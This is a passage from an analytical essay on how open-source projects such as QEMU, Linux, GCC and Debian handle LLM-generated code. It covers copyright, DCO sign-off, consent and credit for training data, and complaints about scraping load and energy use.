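chardet's *Changelog* (2026) shows that Blanchard changed the licence of all the 7.x releases to 0BSD on 24 March. 0BSD lets people do anything with the code and doesn't require a notice. This largely removes the problem Fontana raised, since a licence without conditions leaves nothing to enforce. But it doesn't resolve Pilgrim's complaint. If the new version contains Pilgrim's protected expression, Blanchard had no more right to release it under 0BSD than under MIT.

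No court has ruled on the chardet dispute. Bradley Kuhn said he was leading an analysis of it at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that enforces the GPL. He said commercial users of chardet should call their lawyers in the meantime.

If it is lawful to rewrite a copyleft program with an LLM, copyleft becomes easier to avoid. Programmers could always write a new program that did the same job, but it used to take months. This is a serious problem for copyleft but a weak argument for banning generated contributions, because even if GCC refused every generated line, somebody else could still ask an LLM to write a replacement for it.

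### Owned by others or by nobody

Critics of generated code, including elementary in its policy, often object both that nobody owns it and that it may belong to others. Both can be true of LLM output in general, and even of one patch, if the model copied one function from a GPL library and generated another from scratch. They can't both be true of the same lines, because lines that contain a library author's protected expression have an owner.

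A maintainer looking at a particular function usually doesn't know which is true, and the possible results differ by licence:

| Who owns the generated function | Effect on an MIT project | Effect on a GPL project |
|---|---|---|
| Another project's authors | May infringe, unless the project meets their licence terms | May infringe, unless the project meets their licence terms |
| The contributor | No problem | No problem |
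| Nobody | Can't insist on the notice for that function | Can't insist on source code for that function |

A GPL project has a problem in two of the three cases, so it can reasonably hesitate even if it hasn't decided which case applies. The third case causes almost no problems for a permissive project, so how cautious it should be depends on how likely it is that somebody else owns the code.

A contributor who thoroughly rewrites a generated function may come to own most of its expression, but if the model's draft copied someone else's function, her version may still be a derivative of that function. GCC's refusal of code "derived from" LLM output is therefore broader than it needs to be to keep the GPL enforceable, though it makes more sense as protection against other people's copyright claims.

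## Whether a contributor can honestly certify generated code

A contributor has to sign off her patch before anyone knows whether a generated function belongs to another project, to her or to nobody. QEMU's developers banned generated code because of this uncertainty. They argued that the person signing can't tell whether the code infringes copyright, so they didn't need to show that it does. The total ban lasted from June 2025 until December 2026, when QEMU began accepting small generated changes for reasons quite different from those its developers had given for the ban.

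### The argument for QEMU's ban

The policy that Berrangé drafted and QEMU adopted in 2025 rests on an argument with four steps:

1. To satisfy the DCO, a contributor has to "fully understand the copyright and license status" of what she submits.
2. The status of LLM output is unsettled.
3. So she can't credibly certify generated code under clause (b), for work based on earlier code, or clause (c), for code passed along from someone else.
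4. QEMU requires that certification and won't accept the legal risk of going without it, so it must decline the code.

To support the second step, the policy notes that training data often includes a lot of material under restrictive terms. Training only on open source code wouldn't necessarily help, because some open source licences are incompatible with QEMU's.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because many of the unsettled legal questions have little bearing on the contributor's right to submit. Unlawful training doesn't by itself make a patch infringing, and if nobody owns the output, she doesn't need anyone's permission. The most important question is whether this patch copies somebody's protected code. The law on that is fairly settled, but she lacks the facts to apply it.

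The third step leaves out clause (a), which covers work the contributor created in whole or in part. A programmer who writes half a function and has a model finish it could plausibly sign under that clause. To exclude her, QEMU would have to argue that she doesn't know she has the right to submit the generated half, which again depends on whether the model copied it.

### From draft to rule

Berrangé (2024) had already made the argument in a May 2024 draft. In his covering letter, he wrote that everyone knew these tools existed, so QEMU's silence amounted to tacit acceptance. He described himself as "anti-risk" rather than against AI tools, and thought vendors had an interest in playing down the legal questions. The draft then stalled for a year. When Armbruster asked why, Berrangé said he was concerned it might go too far in interpreting the DCO.

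Armbruster thought the text was basically fine, and that a project could relax a strict policy more easily than tighten a loose one. But he softened the claim that complying with the DCO was currently impossible, saying only that it was unclear how anyone could comply. If compliance is impossible, nobody should sign off generated code, but if it's merely unclear, many of the sign-offs might be true and the project is choosing not to risk accepting them. The stronger claim that certification wasn't credible remained in the message accompanying the patch. Stefan Hajnoczi merged the patch in June 2025.

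When Tsirkin asked for an exception for mechanical clean-ups, Berrangé conceded that a change not protected by copyright trivially complies with the DCO, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But he didn't want the policy to mention this, because the boundary is unclear and contributors might stop questioning whether their own changes qualified. Tsirkin replied that the policy as written didn't make contributors question anything, since it flatly forbade the tools. He had a point, since QEMU was refusing some patches that its own reasoning allowed, in exchange for a rule that was easier to remember.

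The policy let contributors apply for exceptions, but at first they had to demonstrate that the copyright and licence status of the tool's output was clear, which nobody could do according to the policy's second step. Later in 2025 QEMU changed the process so that a contributor would explain what she wanted to use AI for and agree with the project on why certification was credible in that case. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini explained that exceptions don't solve the copyright problem but "take a position that a reasonable contributor could have". In a related change, Bonzini made clear that exceptions applied in addition to the DCO, so the signer was still responsible for the whole patch, including any generated parts.

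In September 2025, Bonzini (2025) proposed the first such exception, for mechanical changes that a programmer could reasonably make in only one way. He argued that using an LLM does not affect whether a contributor can certify a change she could also make in a text editor. Peter Maydell, another developer, preferred a simple "'no' until the legal picture becomes less murky", because any exception would require somebody to judge what was risky. Bonzini said he could accept no exception if that was the consensus, and the policy still listed none in May 2026.

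### Certainty or reasonable belief

The DCO's wording supports two readings of how much a contributor must know before she signs. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" suggests that an honest belief is enough, but it refers to earlier work she has in mind, and an LLM user usually doesn't know of any. The phrase also qualifies only clause (b), so a strict reader can say that under clause (a) she must have the right to submit the code, not just believe that she does.

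A contributor can, however, certify a patch honestly and still be wrong. In the illustrative figures used earlier for copying, 1% of patches match existing code and one in twenty of those matches infringes, so a contributor who signs off a generated patch would be right 1,999 times out of 2,000. The certification seems credible by the standards people apply to most statements.

A defender of the ban could compare a contributor who uses an LLM to someone with a lottery ticket. The ticket will almost certainly lose, but its owner shouldn't say before the draw that it has lost, because she knows only the odds. The contributor may know that models rarely copy, but not where this particular function came from. If signing off means claiming to know that, she shouldn't sign.

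This standard would also exclude a lot of code that people write from memory, although nobody suggests that QEMU should refuse such code. A programmer who has read GPL drivers for twenty years and now writes a buffer for a network card can't list everything that influenced her. She may be reproducing a routine she has forgotten reading, and courts have held people liable for unconscious copying. She may not be sure whether her employer owns the code she writes at weekends. She can't be sure of the copyright status of a short function either, since Berrangé himself thought that opinions differed on which code copyright protects.

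Unlike an LLM user, a programmer working without an LLM would usually know if she had pasted code from somewhere. But all she can honestly certify is that she didn't knowingly copy anything, and the LLM user can certify that too. A project that accepts her signature but refuses the LLM user's needs evidence that unnoticed copying is substantially more common with LLMs, and there is no comparable figure for how often people copy code without noticing.

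Reasonable belief is therefore the better reading, because the DCO doesn't work for ordinary contributors under any other. Even under this reading, there are some generated patches that nobody should sign. A contributor who asks for twelve lines that connect two of QEMU's own data structures has good reason to think the result is new, because no other project has those structures. If she asks for a complete decompressor for a popular file format, she should expect that the model was trained on several, so she has much less reason to think the result is new. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" wouldn't help her much if she had deliberately not checked whether the code was copied.

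### The Linux kernel, the Linux Foundation and Red Hat

The Linux kernel's developers use the same certificate as QEMU but reached the opposite conclusion. Under their rule that only a human may sign off, the signature is mainly an acceptance of responsibility. The rule doesn't help the signer find out where the code came from, but maintainers have always accepted code whose origin they couldn't check.

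The kernel's developers have since become more permissive. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in October that contributors no longer had to tag AI-assisted patches. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) adds that Torvalds called a ban on AI "utterly stupid". Without the tag, if a model turned out to have reproduced a particular library, the kernel's developers would have no reliable list of patches to check and would depend on what each signer remembered.

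The Linux Foundation's guidance on generative AI lets its projects accept generated code on two main conditions. The AI tool's terms must not restrict the output in a way that conflicts with the project's licence. And if the output includes somebody else's copyrighted material, the contributor should confirm that she has permission to use it, and pass on the notices and licence information. She can easily check the first condition by reading the tool's terms. The second depends on her recognising copied material, which is the problem QEMU began with. It can reasonably require her to act on any copied material she finds, but it can't ensure that she will find it.

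Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, has argued that the DCO never required every line to be a person's own creative expression, since developers have always signed off routine code that copyright doesn't protect. That answers an objection about authorship but doesn't address copying, a risk Red Hat judged acceptable while conceding that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored". Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, quoted that concession in support of keeping some limits. He pointed out that QEMU's individual developers don't have a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them from their work for a long time.

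Red Hat's view doesn't seem to have determined QEMU's. Berrangé, Armbruster, Wolf, Tsirkin and Bonzini all wrote from Red Hat addresses, so the company's employees argued both for the ban and for relaxing it.

### The balance of risk

Bonzini posted his proposal to relax the ban on 28 May 2026 and a revised version the next day, basing much of the explanation on a message from Wolf, who had reviewed and approved the original ban. He wrote that the concern behind the policy hadn't changed. In the first version, he described the copyright and licence status of LLM output as unsettled. In the second, he wrote more precisely that the law seemed to be converging on the view that copyright doesn't protect the output, while the question of unintentional copying was still open.

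In his view, the "balance of risk" had shifted. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code hadn't run into serious legal trouble so far, and organisations such as Red Hat had found the risk acceptable. The lack of serious legal trouble is only moderate evidence that the risk is low, because few copyright owners search other people's projects for their code, and a dispute may come years after the copying. Still, if infringement were common and easy to notice, somebody would probably have complained by then.

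Bonzini proposed allowing generated code where the consequences of a copyright violation would be "easy to revert and unlikely to spread". He named four categories: tests, documentation and comments, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Reviewers would see from a line beginning "AI-used-for:" whether AI had helped with code, tests, documentation or research. Bonzini's limit for QEMU was meant to keep mistakes easy to undo and the reviewers' workload bearable, while GCC's similar threshold of about 15 lines is an estimate of when copyright protects a change.

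The proposal deleted the sentence that required contributors to fully understand the copyright status of their code. It had to, because if nobody can truthfully certify generated code, a signature on a ten-line test is as false as one on a core component, however easily the test could be reverted. By allowing the test, QEMU's developers would accept that a contributor can sign in good faith without being certain, and would ask instead how much damage a mistake could do.

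### A removable test and a core component

A numerical example makes the case for treating tests differently clearer. The expected cleanup time from accepting a patch is p × C, where p is the chance that the patch contains infringing code and C is the number of hours needed to remove and replace that code. The hours below are invented. The probabilities use the earlier assumptions, so each function has a 0.05% chance of infringing, and the chance that a component of 200 functions contains at least one infringing function is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 9.5%.

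| | One generated test | Core component of 200 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved by generating it | 1 | 100 |
| Hours to remove and replace it | 2 | 2,000 |
| Chance that it contains infringing code | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| Expected cost | 0.001 hours | 190 hours |

The component would take a lot of work to replace because other developers have spent years building on it. On these figures, QEMU should accept the test and refuse the component, because accepting the component would add 90 more hours of work than it saves.

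The result for the component depends heavily on guesses. If people notice only one infringement in ten, its expected loss falls to 19 hours and it becomes worth accepting. The same might happen if the project could replace the one offending function and keep the other 199. The result for the test hardly depends on such guesses, because accepting it is worthwhile unless the chance of having to remove it exceeds 50%. Even if every infringement also led to a 200-hour dispute, the test's expected loss would rise by only 0.1 hours. This makes Bonzini's approach attractive, because a project can decide about tests without knowing how often models copy.

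Reversibility is a stronger reason to allow some of the four categories than others. A mechanical change to 300 files can be tedious to undo once other patches depend on it. The better reason to allow it, which Bonzini gave in 2025, is that there is only one sensible way to write it. Documentation is easy to remove, but it's prose, which copyright protects more readily than functional code. (Maydell and Bonzini were unenthusiastic about generated documentation because no compiler or test will catch its mistakes.) Reverting a bug fix brings back the bug until someone writes another fix.

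Deleting infringing code from the next release also doesn't undo the copies already made, and distributions may have shipped it for years. A project that acts quickly will probably satisfy most authors, who want the copying to stop, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What QEMU accepts now

Maydell agreed with most of the proposal but objected to letting individual maintainers approve larger contributions. He argued that a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for extra review work, but if the worry is having to remove tainted code later, the limit should apply to everyone, because that work would fall on the whole project. Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might judge a piece of code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. Bonzini gave the example of adjusting QEMU code while the kernel interface it depends on is still changing, where a human has provided the design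 and separating the generated adjustments from the rest would make little sense. Their replies show that some larger patches are safe, but Maydell's point about who should decide still stands, because if a maintainer misjudges a patch, other people have to remove it.

The proposal wasn't merged straight away. Bennée's *AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills* combined a version of it with AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, and discussion continued. QEMU changed its rules in December, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report that links to AGENTS.md for the new rules. QEMU now accepts generated code on certain conditions, including an "AI-used-for:" line, and the developers who submit it are responsible for it. It doesn't yet accept large generated changes, because the community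 hasn't reached a consensus on them. OpenNET mentions only small amounts of code, so it isn't clear whether the 20-line limit still applies.

The new rules are stricter about conversation than about code. Only a human may write to maintainers, open issues, send pull requests or post to the mailing lists. Contributors may use AI to correct the grammar of their own writing, and may quote output from automated bug-finding tools. A QEMU contributor can therefore submit a small fix that an LLM wrote but has to explain it in her own words.

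## Whether authors are owed consent, credit or anything in return

QEMU's developers relaxed their ban because they thought the balance of risk had shifted. That would not satisfy an author who thinks an AI company wronged her by training on her code, and she might still think so if every court ruled the training lawful. She could be making any of three complaints:

- Consent: she never agreed to let anyone train a model on her code.
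- Credit: her name and copyright notice get lost between her repository and the model's output.
- Reciprocity: she chose a copyleft licence so that people who improved her code would share their improvements, and the company used the code to build a proprietary model.

A company can address one complaint without addressing the others. If it published the name of everyone whose code it had used, it would give them some credit without having asked any of them for permission.

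A lawful act can still be wrong, as when a scholar passes off a colleague's idea as his own. But an author isn't wronged by every use she dislikes. Reviewers quote novels without asking, and few people think novelists should be able to stop them. So an author who objects to AI models being trained on her code needs a reason why training is different.

### Consent

One argument against requiring further consent is that anyone who chose an open source licence has already agreed. These licences allow use for any purpose, including commercial ones. Someone who released a library in 1995 didn't foresee smartphones, but nobody thinks phone makers should have asked her permission to use it.

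Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, make a cautious version of this argument for a large collection of openly licensed text that they built for training. They concede that an author who chose an open licence may never have considered LLMs. But they point out that most such licences have wording that covers media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". (That phrase comes from a Creative Commons licence. The MIT licence simply permits dealing in the software "without restriction".)

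An author who releases code under an open source licence agrees to its reuse only on certain conditions, and a company that ignores them can't rely on her agreement. Her complaint is then about the missing notice if she used the MIT licence, or about the company's failure to share its code in return if she used the GPL. Consent is a separate complaint mainly for code published without a licence, because its authors agreed to little more than letting people read it.

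For BigCode's first dataset, described in *The Stack* (2022), researchers collected only permissively licensed code. For the second version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), they added files for which they had found no licence. They left out copyleft code, partly because there wasn't much of it and partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about training. If consent is what matters, it seems backwards to exclude people who had given permission on conditions and include people who had given none.

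BigCode let developers opt out of its training data. Before training StarCoder2, the researchers announced their plans on X, updated a tool called "Am I in the Stack" and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. They then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, or 22,066 files out of hundreds of millions. The low number might mean that few programmers mind, or that few heard about the option in time. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence against the first explanation, a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites blocking AI crawlers.

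An opt-out also misses copies. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that the process works one repository at a time, so if someone else has copied the code into another project, as its licence allows, the copy stays in the dataset. Still, BigCode's experience shows that a developer can respect refusals and lose almost none of its data. A company that can't contact millions of authors individually could at least let them opt out.

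The other common reply is that people learn from public code without asking. A reader of the Linux news site LWN made this argument in a 2025 discussion of Debian's AI rules. If using a model trained on proprietary software makes a program unfree, he asked, what about a student who learned by studying proprietary software? Thorsten Glaser, a Debian developer who posts there as mirabilos, answered that copyright law requires a human creator and everything else is "just mechanical derivation". That may explain why a model isn't an author, but not why a company needs permission to train it on code when a student doesn't need permission to study the same code.

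A better answer is that the student becomes one more programmer, who may later send the project a fix, while the company sells what its model learned to millions of customers. But someone who studies public code and writes a best-selling textbook also profits on a large scale, and we don't expect them to ask permission. It's also risky for free software developers to insist that learning creates a debt. In a comment in the same discussion, *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) worries about a norm under which nobody who had read the source of glibc, a copyleft C library, could send patches to its MIT-licensed rival musl.

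The complaint about consent is fairly weak for openly licensed code. It's stronger for code with no licence, and stronger still when the author refused consent.

### Credit

An author who uses the MIT license asks only that copies of her code keep the copyright and license notice. If a model outputs forty lines of her library without the notice, she loses the one thing she asked for, however a court rules on the training. Comparing models to human learners supports her complaint, since a person who copied those lines by hand would also have to keep the notice.

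Most generated code doesn't copy a particular source. A model might write a date parser that resembles no particular existing one, though it could do so only because it had trained on thousands of them. A programmer who had learned from the same parsers wouldn't list them all, and the MIT licence wouldn't require her to. Demanding credit for influence as well as for copying holds LLM users to a stricter standard than programmers have applied to each other.

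The demand still has some merit. A programmer who learned from a library knows that it exists, and may recommend it or report a bug. Someone who gets equivalent code from an LLM may never hear of the library, so its author can lose users and reputation even if the model copied nothing. But the author would suffer the same loss if somebody else wrote a better library.

It is also unclear how anyone could give credit for influence. Kandpal and colleagues say it's fairly easy to follow attribution rules when passing on a dataset, but tracing a model's prediction to the training files behind it is still a research problem. The alternative is to credit everyone, but if the training data contained a million different copyright notices of 60 characters each, the list would take up 60 megabytes. A contributor would have to attach it even to a ten-line bug fix, and no author would gain much from being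 listed.

The usual preparation of training data makes it even harder to credit authors. To protect privacy, Lozhkov and colleagues used a program to redact names and email addresses from the source code, which could also remove some authors' credits. They did publish an identifier for each source file, so an author can confirm that her work was used. Kandpal and colleagues deleted licence statements, page numbers and other boilerplate from the parts of the Common Pile that aren't code before training.

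### Reciprocity

Copyleft authors share their work on the understanding that others will do the same. Software Heritage, the non-profit archive from which BigCode took most of its code, describes public source code as a "digital commons" in a statement on language models (Software Heritage, 2023). On that view, a company that trains a model on public code and keeps the model secret takes from the commons without contributing to it.

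The GPL lets a company that only runs a modified program on its own servers keep its changes to itself. Some authors thought this unfair, and since 2007 they have been able to use the Affero GPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified program over a network to offer its users the source. Many projects have stayed with the ordinary GPL. A language model also isn't an improved version of any program it was trained on. An author who says a company owes her the model it trained on her code is therefore relying on the licence's purpose rather than its terms, and authors disagree about what that purpose is.

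Kühn (2022), in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, argues that software freedom is the goal and copyleft is only a strategy for reaching it. (He is the Bradley Kuhn who was analyzing the chardet dispute in 2026.) He judges any new practice by whether it increases or decreases users' rights to copy, share, modify and reinstall their software. The complaint therefore depends on results. The same proprietary model passes this test when it helps a volunteer finish a free driver and fails it when a company uses it to replace a GPL library with a closed one.

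Companies could also pay authors. The Debian developer Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, would require companies to document their training material, forbid scraping and create ways for them to buy properly sourced data. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote the training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. But a billion dollars divided among the 528 million code files in StarCoder2's largest training set would be less than two dollars a file. Copyleft authors also asked for source code rather than money, and a small payment wouldn't let anyone modify the model.

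Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) sets out the most demanding answer to all three complaints. A committee that the Conservancy convened in 2022, after GitHub announced Copilot, wrote the statement and summarises its ideal for free and open source software (FOSS) as "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". All the training data would be public, identified and under a FOSS licence. So would the weights and the software needed to build the system. The system would help users add licence notices and tell them when it had repeated training text. People would use it only to write FOSS.

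That last condition goes further than copyleft, under which people can write proprietary programs with GPL tools. No open source licence could enforce it. The committee avoids this contradiction by calling its statement aspirational rather than a definition.

Software Freedom Conservancy wrote in *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* that no system met the ideal in June 2026. It asks the community to support people who reject LLMs outright. It says it detests proprietary tools but accepts them as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively accelerate improvements to free software. It also recommends putting generated code under a copyleft licence, so that the contributor gives something back even if the AI company doesn't. Under US law, though, the licence can bind other people only for the parts of the code that a human wrote.

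### Models trained on permitted code

*Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), by a Debian developer, attributes the problems with LLMs to the way companies currently make them, not to anything inherent in building one. A model trained only on material whose authors permitted the use, with all the data published, would test this view.

Publishing a model's training data lets anyone inspect it, but doesn't mean the authors agreed to have their work included. VentureBeat reports that the public training data for Olmo 3, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, includes web pages, scientific papers and code. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the open licence on Dolma, an earlier Ai2 collection, covers the compilation and not the individual documents.

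The makers of the Swiss model Apertus did more about consent. The Decoder reports that they obeyed websites' robots.txt files and applied the refusals in place in January 2025 to pages collected before then. Site owners still had to opt out, so those who did nothing were treated as having agreed. Two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre released version 1.5 of the model on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026).

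The Common Pile comes closest to the test. It holds eight terabytes of text and code from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that allow use, modification and sharing for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues rejected licences that barred commercial use or derivatives. To avoid "licence laundering", where someone reposts another person's work under a licence they had no right to give, they dropped whole sources if they doubted that the licence came from the copyright holder. For web pages, they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They also left out text generated by LLMs, because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed material can produce text that its user may freely license.

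Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) present a rival collection in *Common Corpus*. Kandpal and colleagues criticise it for not keeping full licence details for each document. Without those details, nobody can check the permissions, let alone give credit.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model called Comma on their data. The table compares Comma with the other models. Its assessment of Apertus comes from *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026).

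| Model | What the authors had permitted | How well it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B (2024) | Any reuse with a notice for some code, nothing for the rest | Matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, a model over twice its size | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| Comma, 7 billion weights (2025) | Any use, usually with credit | Beat models of the same size and training budget on over half the tests; lost to Qwen3 8B on most | Kandpal and colleagues |
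| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion weights (2025) | Varies, as the data includes ordinary web pages | Beat Qwen 3 32B on a mathematics test and came close to Gemma 27B | VentureBeat |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Nothing in many cases, but site owners could refuse | Closer to its rivals than before, still weak on key tasks | Ibrahim |

Comma did particularly well on code for its size and budget, so the permitted data it was trained on wasn't poor. But the models in the third column are themselves well behind the leading proprietary models of late 2026, which, unlike Comma, can work through a whole programming task.

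Some of that gap comes from money, since Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion tokens and the first version of Comma on one trillion. Some of it probably comes from the restriction itself. To train a second version on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to reuse some sources up to 16 times, and they expect such repetition to bring diminishing returns. In BigCode's early experiments, small models trained only on permissively licensed code matched earlier code models, but those trained on code under every licence did much better. A project that accepted output only from models like Comma would therefore exclude the tools that most LLM users want. An appendix to a 2025 proposal on Debian's website notes that one person could write a free text editor in the early days of free software, but free software communities can't easily train large models.

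Comma addresses the objection about consent as well as most reuse of open source code does. It also does well on reciprocity, because its makers published the model, the data and the code that produced them. It doesn't fully address the objection about credit, because if it outputs forty lines of an MIT-licensed library, the copyright notice is missing, as it would be from a proprietary model's output.

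The published data at least lets a contributor search for a match, and the Conservancy's ideal system would do that for her. But *StarCoder* warns that BigCode's search tools do not distinguish boilerplate from protected code. To eliminate the problem, a developer would have to train only on code whose authors had waived even the notice requirement, such as public domain and 0BSD code, and there isn't much of that. Even then, Gentoo might not revisit its ban, because it has other concerns.

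### Glaser's rule for Debian

Glaser tried to turn the authors' complaints into a rule. Debian puts packages that meet its Free Software Guidelines in "main", free packages that depend on something outside main in "contrib", and the rest of what it may distribute in "non-free". In April 2025 its developers were discussing a proposal, since withdrawn, to keep AI models out of main if their training data wasn't available (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025).

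Glaser's alternative, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), covers the output as well as the model:

1. A model's makers must have obtained their training material legally and honoured all its licences. Otherwise Debian won't accept the model even in non-free.
2. The package must list the copyright notices from all the training material, apart from anything Debian already packages separately.
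3. To enter main, the model must also have training data that is available, auditable and under free licences, and others must be able to repeat the training with software from main.
4. Anything that someone produces with the model "can at most be as free as the model itself".

The fourth point affects every package, including those unrelated to AI. If a programmer used Copilot to write one function of a calendar program and released the program under the GPL, Debian couldn't put it in main. Glaser's reason is that a model works like a compiler or a lossy compression program, so its output derives from the training material as a compressed photograph derives from the original.

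When Glaser resubmitted the proposal in February 2026, another developer, Ansgar, replied that it would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, the compiler project LLVM and everything that depends on them, and asked what the plan was for dealing with that. These projects would probably be barred from non-free too, because under the first and fourth points, Debian can't accept a model anywhere if it broke its training material's licences, and the model's output can be no freer than the model.

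His reply shows how inconvenient the rule would be, but not that Glaser is wrong about derivation. If generated code did infringe the rights of everyone whose work is in the training data, Debian would have to stop distributing it anyway. In the LWN discussion, a reader called NYKevin raised a stronger objection, to the premise itself. An algorithm could take a novel as input and always output the number 7, which would be a mechanical result of the process but contain nothing of the novel.

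geofft adds that copyleft "subverts copyright; it doesn't embrace it". Free software developers have relied on the limits of copyright to write compatible replacements for proprietary systems. If Debian declared that everything a model produces derives from its training data, geofft fears, it would become harder to argue that those replacements aren't derivative works too. This is a good reason not to stretch the legal concept, but it doesn't answer the moral complaints. Someone can think that AI companies ought to credit programmers without wanting a law that makes them do it.

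The rule also mixes up what Debian owes authors with what it owes users. If a developer trained a model only on free code, with every notice preserved, but needed Nvidia's proprietary CUDA software to do it, Glaser's proposal would confine the model and therefore its output to non-free, even though no author whose code was used would have anything to complain about.

Debian voted on LLMs in August 2026, and none of the eight options in its *General Resolution* (2026) included the rule. The option Glaser seconded, which lost, would have banned LLM-assisted contributions to Debian itself but exempted upstream projects, so Debian could have kept the kernel and Python. If a model's lack of freedom passes to its output, that applies to generated code in the kernel as much as in a packaging script, so a ban with that exemption needs a different justification. The winning option takes no position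 on whether generated code derives from copyrighted works.

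## Whether using a model makes a project complicit in harm

AI companies face complaints not only from authors but also from administrators whose servers are slowed down by crawlers, and from people who live beside gas turbines that power a data centre. Maintainers who take up these complaints argue that the companies do serious wrong, that using their models supports it, and that a project shouldn't support serious wrongdoing when it can easily avoid doing so. They conclude that a project should refuse generated code, because accepting it encourages people to use the models.

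Whether using a model makes a project complicit depends largely on what counts as supporting the harm. A volunteer who has a model fix a bug didn't crawl anyone's website, but she uses some electricity and benefits from past crawling. She may also pay a subscription that funds more crawling, and others may take her use of the model as a sign that she doesn't mind the crawling. These are different reasons for refusing her patch, and some are much stronger than others.

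### The harms objectors name

In February 2026, Debian's developers discussed a draft that would have allowed AI-assisted contributions. One of them, Matthew Vernon, replied that it played down the ethical issues. He thought AI companies were "trying their best to make us all complicit in this unethical behaviour". He complained about scrapers that ignore robots.txt and pose as human visitors, and about AI products that draw people away from the websites the scrapers copied. He also objected to data centres, higher hardware prices, fake nude images and bogus security reports.

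Three of the options in Debian's August vote included an ethical case against LLMs, and none won. Matthias Geiger's proposal A focused on scraping and the resources that training consumes. Ian Jackson's proposal C listed more objections, including environmental damage, the exploitation of authors, risks to users' mental health, fraud and "ownership by horrible people and companies". Jackson concluded that "ethical and safe use of this technology is almost impossible". Holger Levsen, who wrote proposal H, considered the damage to the climate alone a "deal-breaker".

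Only Geiger proposed a ban. Jackson thought a complete ban impractical because many upstream projects use LLMs, so he asked contributors to avoid using them and required disclosure. Levsen wanted a position statement that condemned the use of LLMs but not the people who use them.

The Technology team at Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the Creative Commons licences, stopped accepting AI-generated code in December 2025. In *Avoiding generative AI development tools*, the team argued mainly that the tools didn't help, citing an experiment in which developers using early-2025 tools took 19% longer. That evidence is now old. But the team added that even if the tools helped, it would hesitate to use any that "were developed in a way that harmed others". It also objected to the harmful uses of AI that help pay for the tools.

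Some of these harms have little to do with code. Fake nudes come from image generators, and a developer has no obvious connection to them if the company behind their coding model doesn't make image generators. Scraping and energy use are more closely related to what a contributor does, and both have been easier to quantify.

### What scrapers cost a project's servers

Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) reports in *Creepy crawlies* that git.kernel.org, which serves the Linux kernel's source code, received about six million requests a day in August 2026 for pages showing individual changes. The site has 90 processor cores in five locations, and 14 to 16 of them, about a sixth of its capacity, did nothing but produce those pages for scrapers. All the legitimate visitors together use less than that, including developers who download whole repositories.

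Most of this work is pointless, because anyone can copy the kernel's entire history with one command. The scrapers instead request its 1.48 million changes page by page, and then request them again from the site's 922 copies of the repository. When the administrators blocked the scrapers' addresses, the requests began to come from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which sent four or five and then stopped. The administrators then installed Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small mathematical puzzle. It worked for a few months, until the scrapers started solving the puzzle. A harder puzzle worked for a few more months but made legitimate visitors' phones uncomfortably warm. By August about a third of the requests were getting through.

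The figures are better evidence of the load than of who is responsible for it. Ryabitsev estimates that only 2% of the traffic is legitimate, but he says this relies on generous assumptions, because nobody can tell for certain which visitors are bots. He doesn't name the companies behind the bots, so a contributor can't easily find out whether her model's maker is among them. He also says the site usually goes down because of badly designed automated testing, not scrapers. Debian seems to have fared worse. Geiger wrote that parts of its infrastructure had become unreachable, and compared the scraping to a perpetual denial-of-service attack.

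### How much energy training and coding use

The electricity needed to train a model depends heavily on its size. For the Swiss model Apertus, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that training version 1.0 from scratch took about 5 GWh and the further training behind version 1.5 took 1.1 GWh. Neither figure includes failed attempts and experiments, which can use several times as much electricity as the final run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that this emitted about 150,000 tonnes of CO2 because the electricity came from natural gas. The estimate relies on statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

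Individual coding sessions are harder to estimate, because AI companies don't publish the energy their coding agents use. An agent works in steps, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a test, and at each step the model rereads the whole conversation so far. The system stores the results of earlier processing, so rereading a token takes less energy than reading it for the first time, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

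In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), Couch derived the energy per token from an estimate for an ordinary chatbot question and applied it to his own logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather applied several such methods to eight weeks of his own work. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) compared an estimator that ignores re-reading with one that includes it, using ten weeks of one engineer's logs. The logs covered 42 sessions and 992 million tokens, about 95% of which were re-reading.

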